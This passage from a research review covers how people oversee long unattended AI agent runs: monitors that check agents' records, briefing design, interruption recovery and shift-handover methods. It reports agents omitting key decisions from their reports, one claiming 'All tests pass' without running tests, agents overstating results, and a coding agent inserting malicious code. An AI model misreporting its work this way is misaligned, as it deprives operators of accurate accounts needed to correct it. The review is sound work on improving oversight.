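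Longer records made the task harder. For three of the monitors, the average evidence score without the graph fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of the sessions to 0.42 on the longest third. The graph raised the score on the longest sessions by 0.11, still well below the score on the shortest. A research agent that runs 46 experiments overnight may produce a much longer record than these coding sessions.

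The scores may understate what current models can do, because the researchers ran all eight with extended reasoning switched off or set low. But the test was also easier than real monitoring in some ways, because the researchers told monitors that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising and that every SilentSwap case contained exactly five changes. In an ordinary run, a monitor must also recognize when there is nothing to report.

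If a monitor flags decisions for review, false alarms could take up much of the operator's attention. Suppose an agent makes 500 decisions overnight and ten deserve review. A monitor that catches 60% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise six real issues and about 25 false ones. The operator would read about five flagged decisions for each one that deserved review, and the monitor would still miss four of the ten.

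FeedbackTrace also defines an important decision as one that a user noticed and objected to. A monitor could do well on it and still miss choices like the scoring threshold, which the researcher had no reason to suspect.

The researchers also built the graph into a review system for Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a new method had beaten the baseline with a different search budget, so the gain might not have come from the method. Codex disclosed this only with the review system. The same was true of the main problem in each of the other four tasks, including one where validation data had leaked into training. These results show that such a system can work, but five tasks are too few to establish how often it does.

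### Using one model to report on another

A monitor's list of decisions can have the same faults as the agent's report. Operators can check the items on the list, especially if each comes with evidence, but they can't see what the monitor overlooked.

Models that check agents' reports can also accept too many of their claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a Claude model judged whether the record supported an agent's claims, and a person checked 99 of its verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the person accepted only 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected seven that the person accepted. In one rejected claim, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests.

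Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, so the model may have been biased toward text from its own family. The researchers planned to test this with an unrelated model but never ran the comparison. GPT-6 Astra did much better in Yang and colleagues' test, so leniency is not inevitable. But the two studies used different claims and methods, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the newer model or the better instructions.

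A second monitor helps only to the extent that it misses different things from the first. Suppose an agent leaves 40 important decisions out of its reports, and each of two monitors catches half. About 10 decisions stay hidden if the monitors' misses are independent, but 20 stay hidden if both miss the same decisions, and the second monitor then adds nothing. Models trained on similar data may well miss the same decisions because they classify them as routine.

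The two model judges in AgentMonBench differed by almost 0.10 on average when scoring the objection cases, about twice the average gain from the graph. But they agreed, for every monitor, on whether the graph had raised or lowered that score.

Organizations can test their own monitors with SilentSwap's method, by planting deviations in copies of finished runs and counting how many the monitor reports. They can also include untouched copies to count false alarms. The results would apply only to the kinds of deviation planted, so people would still need to read some complete records, chosen at random rather than by the monitor.

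## What a briefing should contain and how to show it

A monitor that reviews an agent's record overnight might flag 30 decisions, but few operators will read 30 explanations in the morning, so the briefing has to include only the few that matter. Robotics researchers have studied a version of this problem in which a machine has to explain a plan to someone whose beliefs about the world differ from its own.

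### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a case where a machine's plan is the best available given the machine's information, but the supervisor finds it baffling. The paper argues that the machine should correct the supervisor's beliefs until the plan makes sense, because walking the supervisor through the machine's calculations won't help much if they start from facts the supervisor doesn't have.

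A "model" in this work consists of the current state of the world, the goal and the available actions, with each action's requirements, effects and cost. It therefore covers both the operator's mental model and their picture. Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the robot's model, $\mathcal{M}^H$ the human's, and $\pi^*$ the cheapest plan according to the robot's model. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections to $\mathcal{M}^H$, each of which brings it closer to $\mathcal{M}^R$. The explanation is complete if

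$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H + \mathcal{E}) = C^*(\mathcal{M}^H + \mathcal{E})$$

where $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the cost of a plan under a model (infinite if the plan wouldn't work) and $C^*(\mathcal{M})$ is the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. In other words, somebody who accepts the corrections can no longer think of a better plan. A minimally complete explanation achieves this with the fewest corrections.

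Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person watching expects only three steps, because they don't know three facts:

- **A:** driving requires a tucked arm
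- **B:** driving requires a lowered torso
- **C:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso

The search starts from the person's model, adds corrections one at a time and finds the optimal plan after each. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm, and stops at the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal. Three differences give eight possible sets of corrections. If every action is weighted equally, the results are as follows.

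| Corrections | Cheapest plan the person can see | Does the robot's plan make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| A | 4 steps | Yes |
| B | 4 steps, with a separate crouch | No, the torso seems to stay up |
| C | 3 steps | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| A and B | 5 steps | No, the torso seems to stay up |
| A and C | 4 steps | Yes |
| B and C | 4 steps | Yes |
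| A, B and C | 4 steps | Yes |

The shortest explanation is A alone, that the robot tucked its arm because it can't drive otherwise. But a person who accepts A and later learns B, which is also true, will be puzzled again because they don't know that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later true correction can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanations here have two corrections, either A and C or B and C. An operator keeps learning new facts over a run of several days, so the second correction is probably worth including.

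The number of possible sets of corrections doubles with every difference between the models, so 20 differences give more than a million sets. The researchers speed up the search by first trying corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

A machine can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect, even when another plan would be more efficient. Fetch can't do this because it might fall over. An overnight research agent often could. For example, it could keep all six model families if dropping one would save only a few dollars, so the morning's briefing would have one less change to explain.

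### How people choose what to explain

People don't look for the shortest explanation unless they are asked to. In an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), participants played a robot inside a disaster site. Their teammate had a map that might show the rubble in the wrong places, and participants justified 12 routes by marking corrections on it. Twelve people had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between that map and their own. Another ten were also told to use as little information as they felt was needed, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

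The first group may have marked everything because the maps were small and nobody was in a hurry. Still, both groups were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many people in the first group added written notes.

Counting corrections also doesn't settle which ones to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, points out that there can be several smallest explanations and users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The search can handle this by giving each correction its own penalty. For oversight, the obvious choice is a low penalty for corrections that could change the operator's decision. The search would then give the correction about the scoring threshold much higher priority than the one about the crash in experiment 17.

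### Estimating what the operator believes

The main weakness of model reconciliation is that the machine needs a model of what the person believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the machine already has this model, written in the same formal language as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it, and that the learned model might be less detailed than the robot's own or take a different form.

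An explanation can be useless if the robot guesses wrong about what the person already knows. Suppose the person watching Fetch knows A and B but not C, while the robot assumes they know none of the three. If it tells them only A, they learn nothing and still expect it to drive with its torso up and topple.

The messages a system has already sent its operators give a rough estimate of what they believe. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a robot narration system that keeps a history of its messages to avoid repeating itself. The system has three levels of detail. Alert mode includes only what needs the user's attention, info mode gives a short summary without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes everything.

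Neither idea fully suits an overnight run. A summary without numbers would tell the researcher that the agent had "reduced the number of model families", when the important fact is that two of six remain. A message history records what the system sent, but the operator may have skimmed or forgotten it. If last night's message mentioned the spending cap, a strict rule against repetition would omit the cap from this morning's briefing.

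The system could also ask the operator two or three questions before the briefing, such as how many model families they think the agent is testing. This would take about a minute and show which beliefs need correcting, but only for facts that somebody thought to ask about.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method in which the person asks the questions. An operator might ask why the agent didn't test all six families. The planner adds "test all six" as a constraint, makes a new plan and lets the operator compare it with the original. The comparison might show that testing all six would have cost \$340, over the \$200 cap. This method doesn't need an estimate of the operator's beliefs, but the operator must know there was a choice to ask about, so it is more useful after a briefing than in place of one.

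Another problem is that every correction moves the person toward the machine's model, even when the machine is wrong. The *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system wrongly showed the ship on its planned track, and a correction would have led an officer who had begun to doubt this back into the error. In the overnight run, the agent's conclusions look sensible if the researcher accepts that partially correct answers carry no information, but the researcher should dispute that belief. A briefing can include it, but should present it as the agent's assumption and give the researcher a way to overrule it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the person corrects the robot's model instead.

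### Actions, reasons and expectations

Model reconciliation selects facts but gives little guidance on how to present each one. The most influential scheme for presenting them is a transparency model that Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Under this model, a display should show what the machine is doing and plans to do, then its reasoning and constraints, and finally what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. For the dropped model families, that means "two of six families remain", "testing all six would exceed the spending cap" and "the conclusion may not hold for the other four".

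In 2016, Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model with people who commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a backup. Each person completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more, people performed better and trusted the agent more, while their workload and response times did not increase.

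The planted errors make this experiment more informative than most studies of trust. If the agent had always been right, participants could have scored perfectly by accepting everything, and a display that only made them more trusting would have looked like a success. A later systematic review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir also found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added mental workload.

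Those participants handled one recommendation at a time, though. An agent that makes 500 decisions overnight can't give its operator the action, the reason and the expected result for each, since even 30 words per decision would come to 15,000 words. The transparency model is better suited to the few decisions selected for the briefing. The National Academies' committee similarly wants displays for military operations tailored to what each role needs to know, to reduce overload.

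### How long it takes to understand a run

Suh and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees how long they spent making sense of a run's output. The table groups the interviewees by the upper end of their typical run length.

| Longest typical run | People | Time spent understanding the output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 5 | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| 8 hours | 4 | 30 minutes to over 2 hours |
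| More than 19 hours | 2 | Over 2 hours |

The person with the shortest runs spent at least as long understanding a run as the agent spent on it. For longer runs, review time seems to grow much more slowly than run length. Long runs may not contain proportionally more to understand, or people could be giving up on reading everything. The top category has no upper limit, so the two people with the longest runs may have spent far more than two hours.

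Long reviews discourage checking. In the staleness model's example, a two-hour review was never worth doing, but if a better briefing cut the review to 30 minutes, the best interval between checks would be just under two hours.

The interviews also describe three errors that were easy to miss and that a briefing limited to research strategy would have left out. One researcher found by accident that the agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000, which makes the margin of error about ten times as wide. Another traced the failure of an entire experiment to a single wrong "if" statement, and noticed it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found an error in the implementation.

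### Atlas: a run as a tree of choices

Suh and colleagues built Atlas to make such runs easier to review. It shows the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work and opens a card showing what the agent did, why, and what it produced. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, those it deferred and those it ruled out, with its reasons. Users can also arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a dependency graph, and trace any of them back to the turn that produced it.

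Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent investigated each question in a separate run. The runs averaged about 84 minutes and 170 items, mostly papers. Each researcher had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. They could ask the agent questions in both.

Participants then rated how well they could tell what the agent had chosen, why, and what it had considered but not pursued. The median rating was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

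The chat log in the ordinary workspace contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out directions, but participants often failed to find them. So a complete log is not enough, at least for somebody with 20 minutes, and the way information is arranged affects whether people feel they have it. Eight participants treated the ruled-out directions as a list of things they might try next.

There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. One of the three statements behind the transparency rating was "I could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue", and the tree is designed to display those directions. The runs reviewed in Atlas also happened to contain about 39 fewer items on average than those in the other condition, which may have made the work feel a little lighter. On the other hand, participants had only just learned to use Atlas, and three of them found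 it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary workspace.

A bigger concern is that the tree can't show choices the agent didn't recognize as choices, though it makes the acknowledged ones much easier to see. Atlas instructs the agent to end its turns with a note of what it chose, deferred and ruled out, and builds the tree from these notes. If the agent set a sample size without thinking about it, that decision would never become a branch. The instructions also ask for two or three deferred alternatives wherever more than one path is plausible, so some branches may be options the agent listed only to meet that number.

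Atlas contains a useful test for which decisions deserve a person's attention. An unattended agent may stop and raise a decision if a reasonable person could have chosen differently and the choice has real consequences later. The scoring threshold meets both conditions, but an agent might not apply the test to it.

### ParallelPilot: a dashboard for several agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked on the different problem of developers running several coding agents at once. They interviewed 14 such developers, some of whom described agents that had stopped to ask a question and waited unnoticed. One developer had forgotten what they had told an agent by the time they returned to its window.

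ParallelPilot has three parts. A planning screen identifies which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and assigns tasks to agents. A logger keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length account of its changes and decisions, and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows a card for each task. The card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. One click takes the developer to the agent's terminal.

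Sixteen developers worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one without it. Each application had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
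| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the improvements in noticing agents and following progress were large. The last two differences were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control, but control clearly didn't improve as much as awareness did.

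Long and colleagues suggest that noticing that an agent needs help is different from knowing how to help it. Some participants also felt that they understood the work less well with the dashboard, as the generation effect predicts. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which refreshed their memory. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation".

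The study can't show which part of ParallelPilot helped. Better planning alone could have produced much of the gain in throughput, because it let people run more agents without conflicts. The researchers checked that completed tasks had actually changed the code, but participants didn't have to review the code systematically.

The dashboard's signals would also be little help to somebody returning to a long run. The dashboard alerts the developer when an agent finishes, hits an error, asks a question or gets stuck. In the twenty-hour run that rebuilt delta, the agent worked steadily on cases that hardly mattered, so its card would have stayed blue for most of the night.

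### Did people who felt informed know more?

The studies by Suh and colleagues and by Long and colleagues can't answer this because, as both teams acknowledge, they did not measure how accurately participants could tell whether the agent's work was right. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

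The ratings may not reflect knowledge. Self-ratings such as SART seem to measure confidence more than accuracy, and an earlier interface for finding agents' errors improved users' confidence more than their accuracy. A clear tree of decisions could easily have the same effect, because it looks complete.

In one case from the Atlas research, however, the display corrected a false belief. Six participants went on using Atlas for about a week. One of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset. Showing how often this happens would require many such cases and a count of the false beliefs that survived.

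It would not be hard to test Atlas properly. Researchers could plant a known fault in copies of some runs, such as a sample of 20 where the instructions called for 2,000, and leave other runs unchanged. Half the participants would review the runs in Atlas and half in the ordinary workspace. All of them would answer the same probes and decide whether to continue, redirect or stop each run. The 2016 experiment with unmanned vehicles did something similar for single recommendations.

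Even a correct warning may not change what people do. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alert.

### A briefing for the overnight run

The researcher last looked at the chain-of-thought run at ten in the evening and comes back at eight the next morning. The briefing below uses the facts from that example, with invented figures and details where the example has none.

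| Line in the briefing | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "This is the position at 08:00. You last checked at 22:00." | Without a time, an old fact looks current, as MIRIAM's answers could at sea. |
| "Please decide: should partially correct answers earn credit? The ten remaining experiments will give them none unless you change the rule." | This could reverse the main finding. It is a question because people can pass over a warning. |
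| "The agent assumed they should not. The rule discarded 31% of answers with chain-of-thought prompting and 12% without it." | Adding evidence to a report helped readers far more than another mention of the event did. |
| "At 02:00 the agent cut the test from six model families to two, to stay under your spending cap. The results may not hold for the other four." | It corrects a belief that was true at the last check, and gives the action, the reason and the consequence. |
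| "Your research question and spending cap have not changed." | Operators forget their own instructions, as the developer interviewed by Long and colleagues did. |
| "Three experiments crashed. All three tested hypothesis 7, which is therefore untested, not refuted." | The Atlas user who trusted the chat summary had mistaken a failure of this kind for a result. |
| "The agent set aside hypotheses 3 and 9 for lack of suitable data." | Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues used rejected directions to plan their next steps. |
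| "Only the agent has checked these results." | Agents often overstate what their work has achieved, even when their tests pass. |
| "Rescoring the finished experiments would take 20 minutes. Finishing the run under the present rule would take five hours and \$40." | ParallelPilot's users knew when to step in but did not feel significantly better at redirecting agents, so the briefing sets out the options. |

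The briefing is about 140 words long, which takes about 35 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. It omits experiment 17, the 120 papers and most of the 166 reports. Each line should link to the relevant part of the execution record, so that the researcher can look at some discarded answers before deciding.

The line about discarded answers is the most valuable and the hardest to produce. The two percentages show why the rule matters: it removes far more answers from one side of the comparison than from the other. An agent that considers the threshold routine won't calculate them, and a separate monitor may also miss the threshold. The safest approach is probably to have the agent answer a few standing questions before every briefing, whatever the task:

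- What data did you exclude, and by what rule?
- What did you stop testing or make smaller?
- What did you change about how success is measured?
- What did you assume without testing it?

The first, third or fourth question could expose the threshold even if nobody suspected it beforehand. CTXGAP provides some evidence for this approach. In that study, summaries that targeted the kinds of fact reports usually lack helped readers far more than ordinary summaries did, though they were also much longer. The agent can still answer badly, but a reviewer can check an answer such as "I excluded no data" against the code.

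## Re-briefing, handovers and the time needed to recover

An operator returning to a run has to do more than read a briefing. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) divides recovery from an interruption into four stages. In the first, before the interruption, people can leave themselves notes. When they return, they recall what they were doing and why, find out what has changed, and then work out what the changes mean and how to respond.

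The researcher returning to the overnight run can recall the research question in seconds. In the third stage, they notice that the agent now tests two model families instead of six. In the last stage, they realize that the conclusion may not hold for the other four and decide whether to add them back. Most research on interruptions has used tasks that don't change while the person is away, such as programming a video recorder, so it provides little evidence about the third stage.

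People find that stage hard. Without help, they have to compare the present situation with their memory of the earlier one, and that memory contains few details. In experiments with a simulated air-defense display, people without help missed as many as 48% of the significant changes that happened during interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. They missed 30% even while watching. People also overestimate their ability to spot changes, so an operator who glances at a status page and notices nothing new has little reason to assume that nothing has changed.

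### A list of changes or an instant replay

The air-defense figures come from *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005). Thirty-five people monitored about 50 aircraft around a ship and reported significant changes, such as a new aircraft appearing or an unidentified one coming within 50 miles. Each person did three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 changes. The screen went blank without warning five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

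The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five displays. The first was a plain map. The second added a button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. The third had the same button and also marked aircraft with red triangles as they changed. The fourth showed the triangles on the live map, without the replay. The fifth added a table that logged the time of each change, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

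| Display | Change seen live | Change during an interruption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 17 seconds to report | 23 seconds | Many misses and errors |
| Replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds | Half the changes missed |
| Replay with markers | Not given separately | Not given separately | Fewer misses than plain replay |
| Markers on the live map | Not given separately | Not given separately | Few misses, most errors |
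| Table of changes | 1 second | 10 seconds | No misses, fewest errors |

Replay made people slower than having no help at all. Replaying a two-minute interruption takes only six seconds, but the viewer has to spot the changes at 20 times normal speed while the live situation moves on. People still used the plain replay about 32 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions. How often operators use a recovery tool is therefore poor evidence that it helps them. Scrolling quickly through an agent's transcript is the nearest equivalent to a replay, and it probably works no better.

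The markers on the live map failed differently because they showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and people often guessed. Someone reading an agent's report is in a similar position when the report mentions an event without describing it.

The table had a large advantage that a long agent run would not offer, because the researchers had defined in advance which changes counted and software could log all of them. Nobody can write such a definition for every choice a research agent might make, and the monitors that look for those choices miss many. The experiment shows how much it helps to state a change explicitly once it has been detected. St. John and colleagues were also testing their own tool, with an average of seven people per display, though the difference between one second and 17 is hard to attribute to chance.

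The best place for the list may depend on what the operator is doing. Circling changed aircraft on the map cluttered it, and people took 29% longer to find critical changes than when they used a table at the side. But in a different task, people supervising a mission did better after interruptions when new messages appeared directly on the map. St. John and Smallman suggest that returning operators can tolerate the clutter because catching up is their main job then. A system could therefore log changes quietly while the operator is busy and display them prominently when the operator returns.

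### Why drivers' takeover times don't transfer

The best-known measurements of recovery time come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond when they had to take over.

Drivers need longer to understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving once scenes lasted seven to 12 seconds, but estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle.

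A driver can therefore be steering for several seconds before knowing where the other cars are. Operators of agents can also act before they understand the situation, because they can type "continue" in a second but need much longer to find out what they are telling the agent to continue.

Recovery times measured in seconds don't carry over to long autonomous runs, because a driver can see nearly everything they need to know on the road. How the truck ahead got into its lane doesn't matter. After an overnight run, the operator may find a finished-looking chart and still have to learn the important facts, which are that the agent dropped four model families at two in the morning and threw away partially correct answers before drawing it. The researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed spent between half an hour and more than two hours understanding a long run, at least 90 times as long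 as the longest traffic scene. A closer comparison is a change of shift, when one person takes over a process that another has been following for hours.

### How control rooms hand over

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, studied shift changes and breaks at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railroad dispatch center and an ambulance dispatch center in Toronto. They looked for 21 handover strategies and found 19 of them in at least one setting. Handovers typically took one to five minutes at the ambulance dispatch center and 10 to 15 minutes at the nuclear plants.

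The conversations could be short because the incoming person also used other sources. In all four settings they checked the displays, and in mission control, the nuclear plants and the railroad center they also read recent log entries beforehand. The outgoing person could then concentrate on what the displays didn't show. Ambulance dispatchers rarely mentioned where the ambulances were, since a map showed that, but they mentioned a wrong position on the map or a broken stretcher. An agent's briefing could likewise point out where the dashboard is misleading.

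Mission control did the most to prevent misunderstandings. The outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift, then worked alongside the incoming controller for an hour. Controllers also passed on their team's position on decisions that might come up again. One team thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return to Earth, and explained its position so that the next shift could defend it. During one undiagnosed fault in a power unit, the outgoing controller delayed the handover for several hours.

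Mission control also gave two on-call staff a 15-minute update every day so that they could take over quickly if necessary. They were in a similar position to an operator who is responsible for an agent running in the background but is usually busy with something else.

Patterson and colleagues described what careful organizations do but didn't test whether any of these strategies worked, and the observers had originally collected their notes for other purposes. Even in these organizations, incoming staff did little to challenge what they heard. Of 75 questions recorded during 16 shuttle handovers, only eight were attempts to detect an error, such as asking whether the other person knew something for sure.

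### The I-PASS trials

Hospitals have tested handovers much more thoroughly. The best-supported method is I-PASS, whose name is a mnemonic for its five parts. The last column of the table below applies each part to the overnight run.

| Part | On a hospital ward | For the overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Whether anything needs a decision now |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is there and how treatment has gone | The research question, and what the agent has found and changed |
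| Action list | Tests and treatments still to do | The ten remaining experiments |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | What to drop if the money runs out |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the situation | The researcher restates the situation |

Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the method in nine hospitals that train pediatricians (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They trained doctors in the method, had senior staff observe handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the new habits going. They compared 5,516 admissions before the change with 5,224 after it. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

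The results varied between hospitals. According to AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of handover research, three had no significant reduction in errors, and one recorded more errors than before. The average reduction of 23% was half the 46% reduction found with a precursor of I-PASS in an earlier study of two wards in one hospital.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the hospitals improved for other reasons. Better handovers would probably do little to prevent falls or hospital-acquired infections, and neither changed, which is slight evidence against a general improvement in care. But medication errors didn't change either, and one might have expected better handovers to reduce those.

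Evidence from later studies is weaker. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a rollout that the original developers led at 32 hospitals, with outside coaches. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 written handovers in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). They found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and the other clinical outcomes they tracked did not change significantly. AHRQ found two randomized trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patients. These trials mostly measured outcomes, such as length of stay, that a better handover might not affect.

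AHRQ gives a moderate rating to the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. It raised the rating from low partly because standardized communication has worked in other fields, such as air travel, and because theory gives good reason to expect a benefit. There is therefore stronger evidence that I-PASS improves the information people pass on than that it reduces errors and harm.

An agent would use the format every time, which people often don't. AHRQ cites a review of a similar method, SBAR, in which adherence improved greatly only in classrooms. But an agent could still satisfy the format with a useless entry, such as "Contingency plans: none identified."

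### Why the receiver should restate the situation

Most of the information in a handover goes to the incoming person, so the outgoing person can't tell what has been understood. They can find out if the incoming person restates it. Suppose the researcher reads the morning briefing and writes, "Three hypotheses failed, and I'll drop them," when the briefing reported three crashed experiments, all testing the same hypothesis. Anyone with access to the record can now correct the mistake before the researcher acts on it.

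Probes could reveal this too, but somebody would have to guess which fact the researcher had misunderstood, whereas a restatement can reveal it without that guess. Restating the briefing should also help the operator remember it, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves (the generation effect), though repeating it word for word would provide little of this benefit. It is better to ask the operator what they will do next and why, since the answer exposes mistakes of comprehension as well as memory.

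There is little direct evidence for this part of the method. The I-PASS trials introduced all five parts together, along with the training. Patterson and colleagues saw no one read information back during handovers in any of their four settings, although overlapping shifts in mission control gave staff other chances to catch misunderstandings.

The closest test is a randomized trial in seven German intensive-care wards, described by AHRQ. Doctors used either a handover checklist that included reading back and discussing risks, or an unrelated checklist on the same tablets. Across 1,038 admissions, the handover checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care, though patients had better organ-function scores in the first 24 hours. Because the doctors received only brief instructions and the trial tested the checklist as a whole, its results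 can't show whether reading back helped.

Asking operators to restate the situation is useful mostly because it takes a minute and reveals false beliefs that nobody had thought to ask about. It can't reveal a mistake that the operator and the agent share. For example, if the agent wrongly treats partially correct answers as carrying no information and the operator accepts this, the operator's restatement will match the agent's account.

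### Choosing when to brief the operator

A re-briefing also needs something to start it. The main options fail in different ways.

| Trigger | Cost of interruption | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Regular, even when there is no news | Damage done between briefings | Mission control's daily updates for on-call staff, whose effect nobody tested |
| Milestone | Low if milestones are few | Runs that stall or change direction before the next one | 11 of 21 users in *Hedwig*'s survey preferred it |
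| Departure from plan | High if every departure counts | Bad choices that the plan allowed | Rover teams compare results with predictions; agents skip about 28% of planned steps |
| Agent's uncertainty | Low if the agent seldom asks | Mistakes the agent makes confidently | Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it on complex tasks |
| Pause until the operator is up to date | Highest, because work stops | Choices made before the pause | Mission control delayed a handover during a fault; users approve 97% of permission requests |

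Only fixed-interval checks work even if neither the agent nor a monitor notices anything. When the agent rebuilding the solar compiler stopped after 141 minutes, it reached no milestone and asked no question, but a scheduled check would have found it idle. The square-root formula gives a starting point for the interval, and event-based triggers can handle whatever can't wait that long.

The system needs to filter which departures from the plan it reports to the operator. If it departed from the plan at 28% of steps, a 50-step plan would produce about 14 departures, many of them sensible. If the operator had written down beforehand which parts of the plan mattered, such as testing all six model families, the system could report only the departures that affected those parts.

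Milestones work best when they coincide with a change in what the agent is doing, as the last of the 34 matches did in the run that rebuilt delta. But they may come at a bad time for the operator. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of notifications have found natural breaks in a person's work when interruptions are least disruptive. The agent could prepare a briefing as soon as it reaches a milestone and deliver it at the operator's next break, unless the matter is urgent.

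A pause is the only trigger that prevents the agent's next action. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, propose that an agent should need fresh authorization before it goes beyond the original scope, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside tools. Pausing is hard to justify, though, for work that can be undone. If the agent reaches a choice at two in the morning and the researcher returns at eight, pausing loses six hours. If the agent instead saves its state and carries on, those hours are wasted only if the researcher would have chosen differently. Carrying on can also waste money, so it may still be worth pausing when a branch is expensive.

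A pause also doesn't ensure that the operator catches up. An operator who approves nearly every request can approve a request to resume just as quickly. Asking the operator for a restatement before work resumes would make such quick approval harder.

### Using short waits

Operators can also keep up with a run while they wait for the agent. Pu and colleagues studied "micro-waits", the few minutes many agents take to respond, by interviewing 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. Ten often watched the agent for errors, but most found the record of its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they intended. They couldn't plan around the waits because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

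The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. Sidecar reads the agent's run and lists decisions that the user never specified, along with directions the user might explore. It can't act on the main task, so people can try out half-formed ideas in it before sending any to the main agent.

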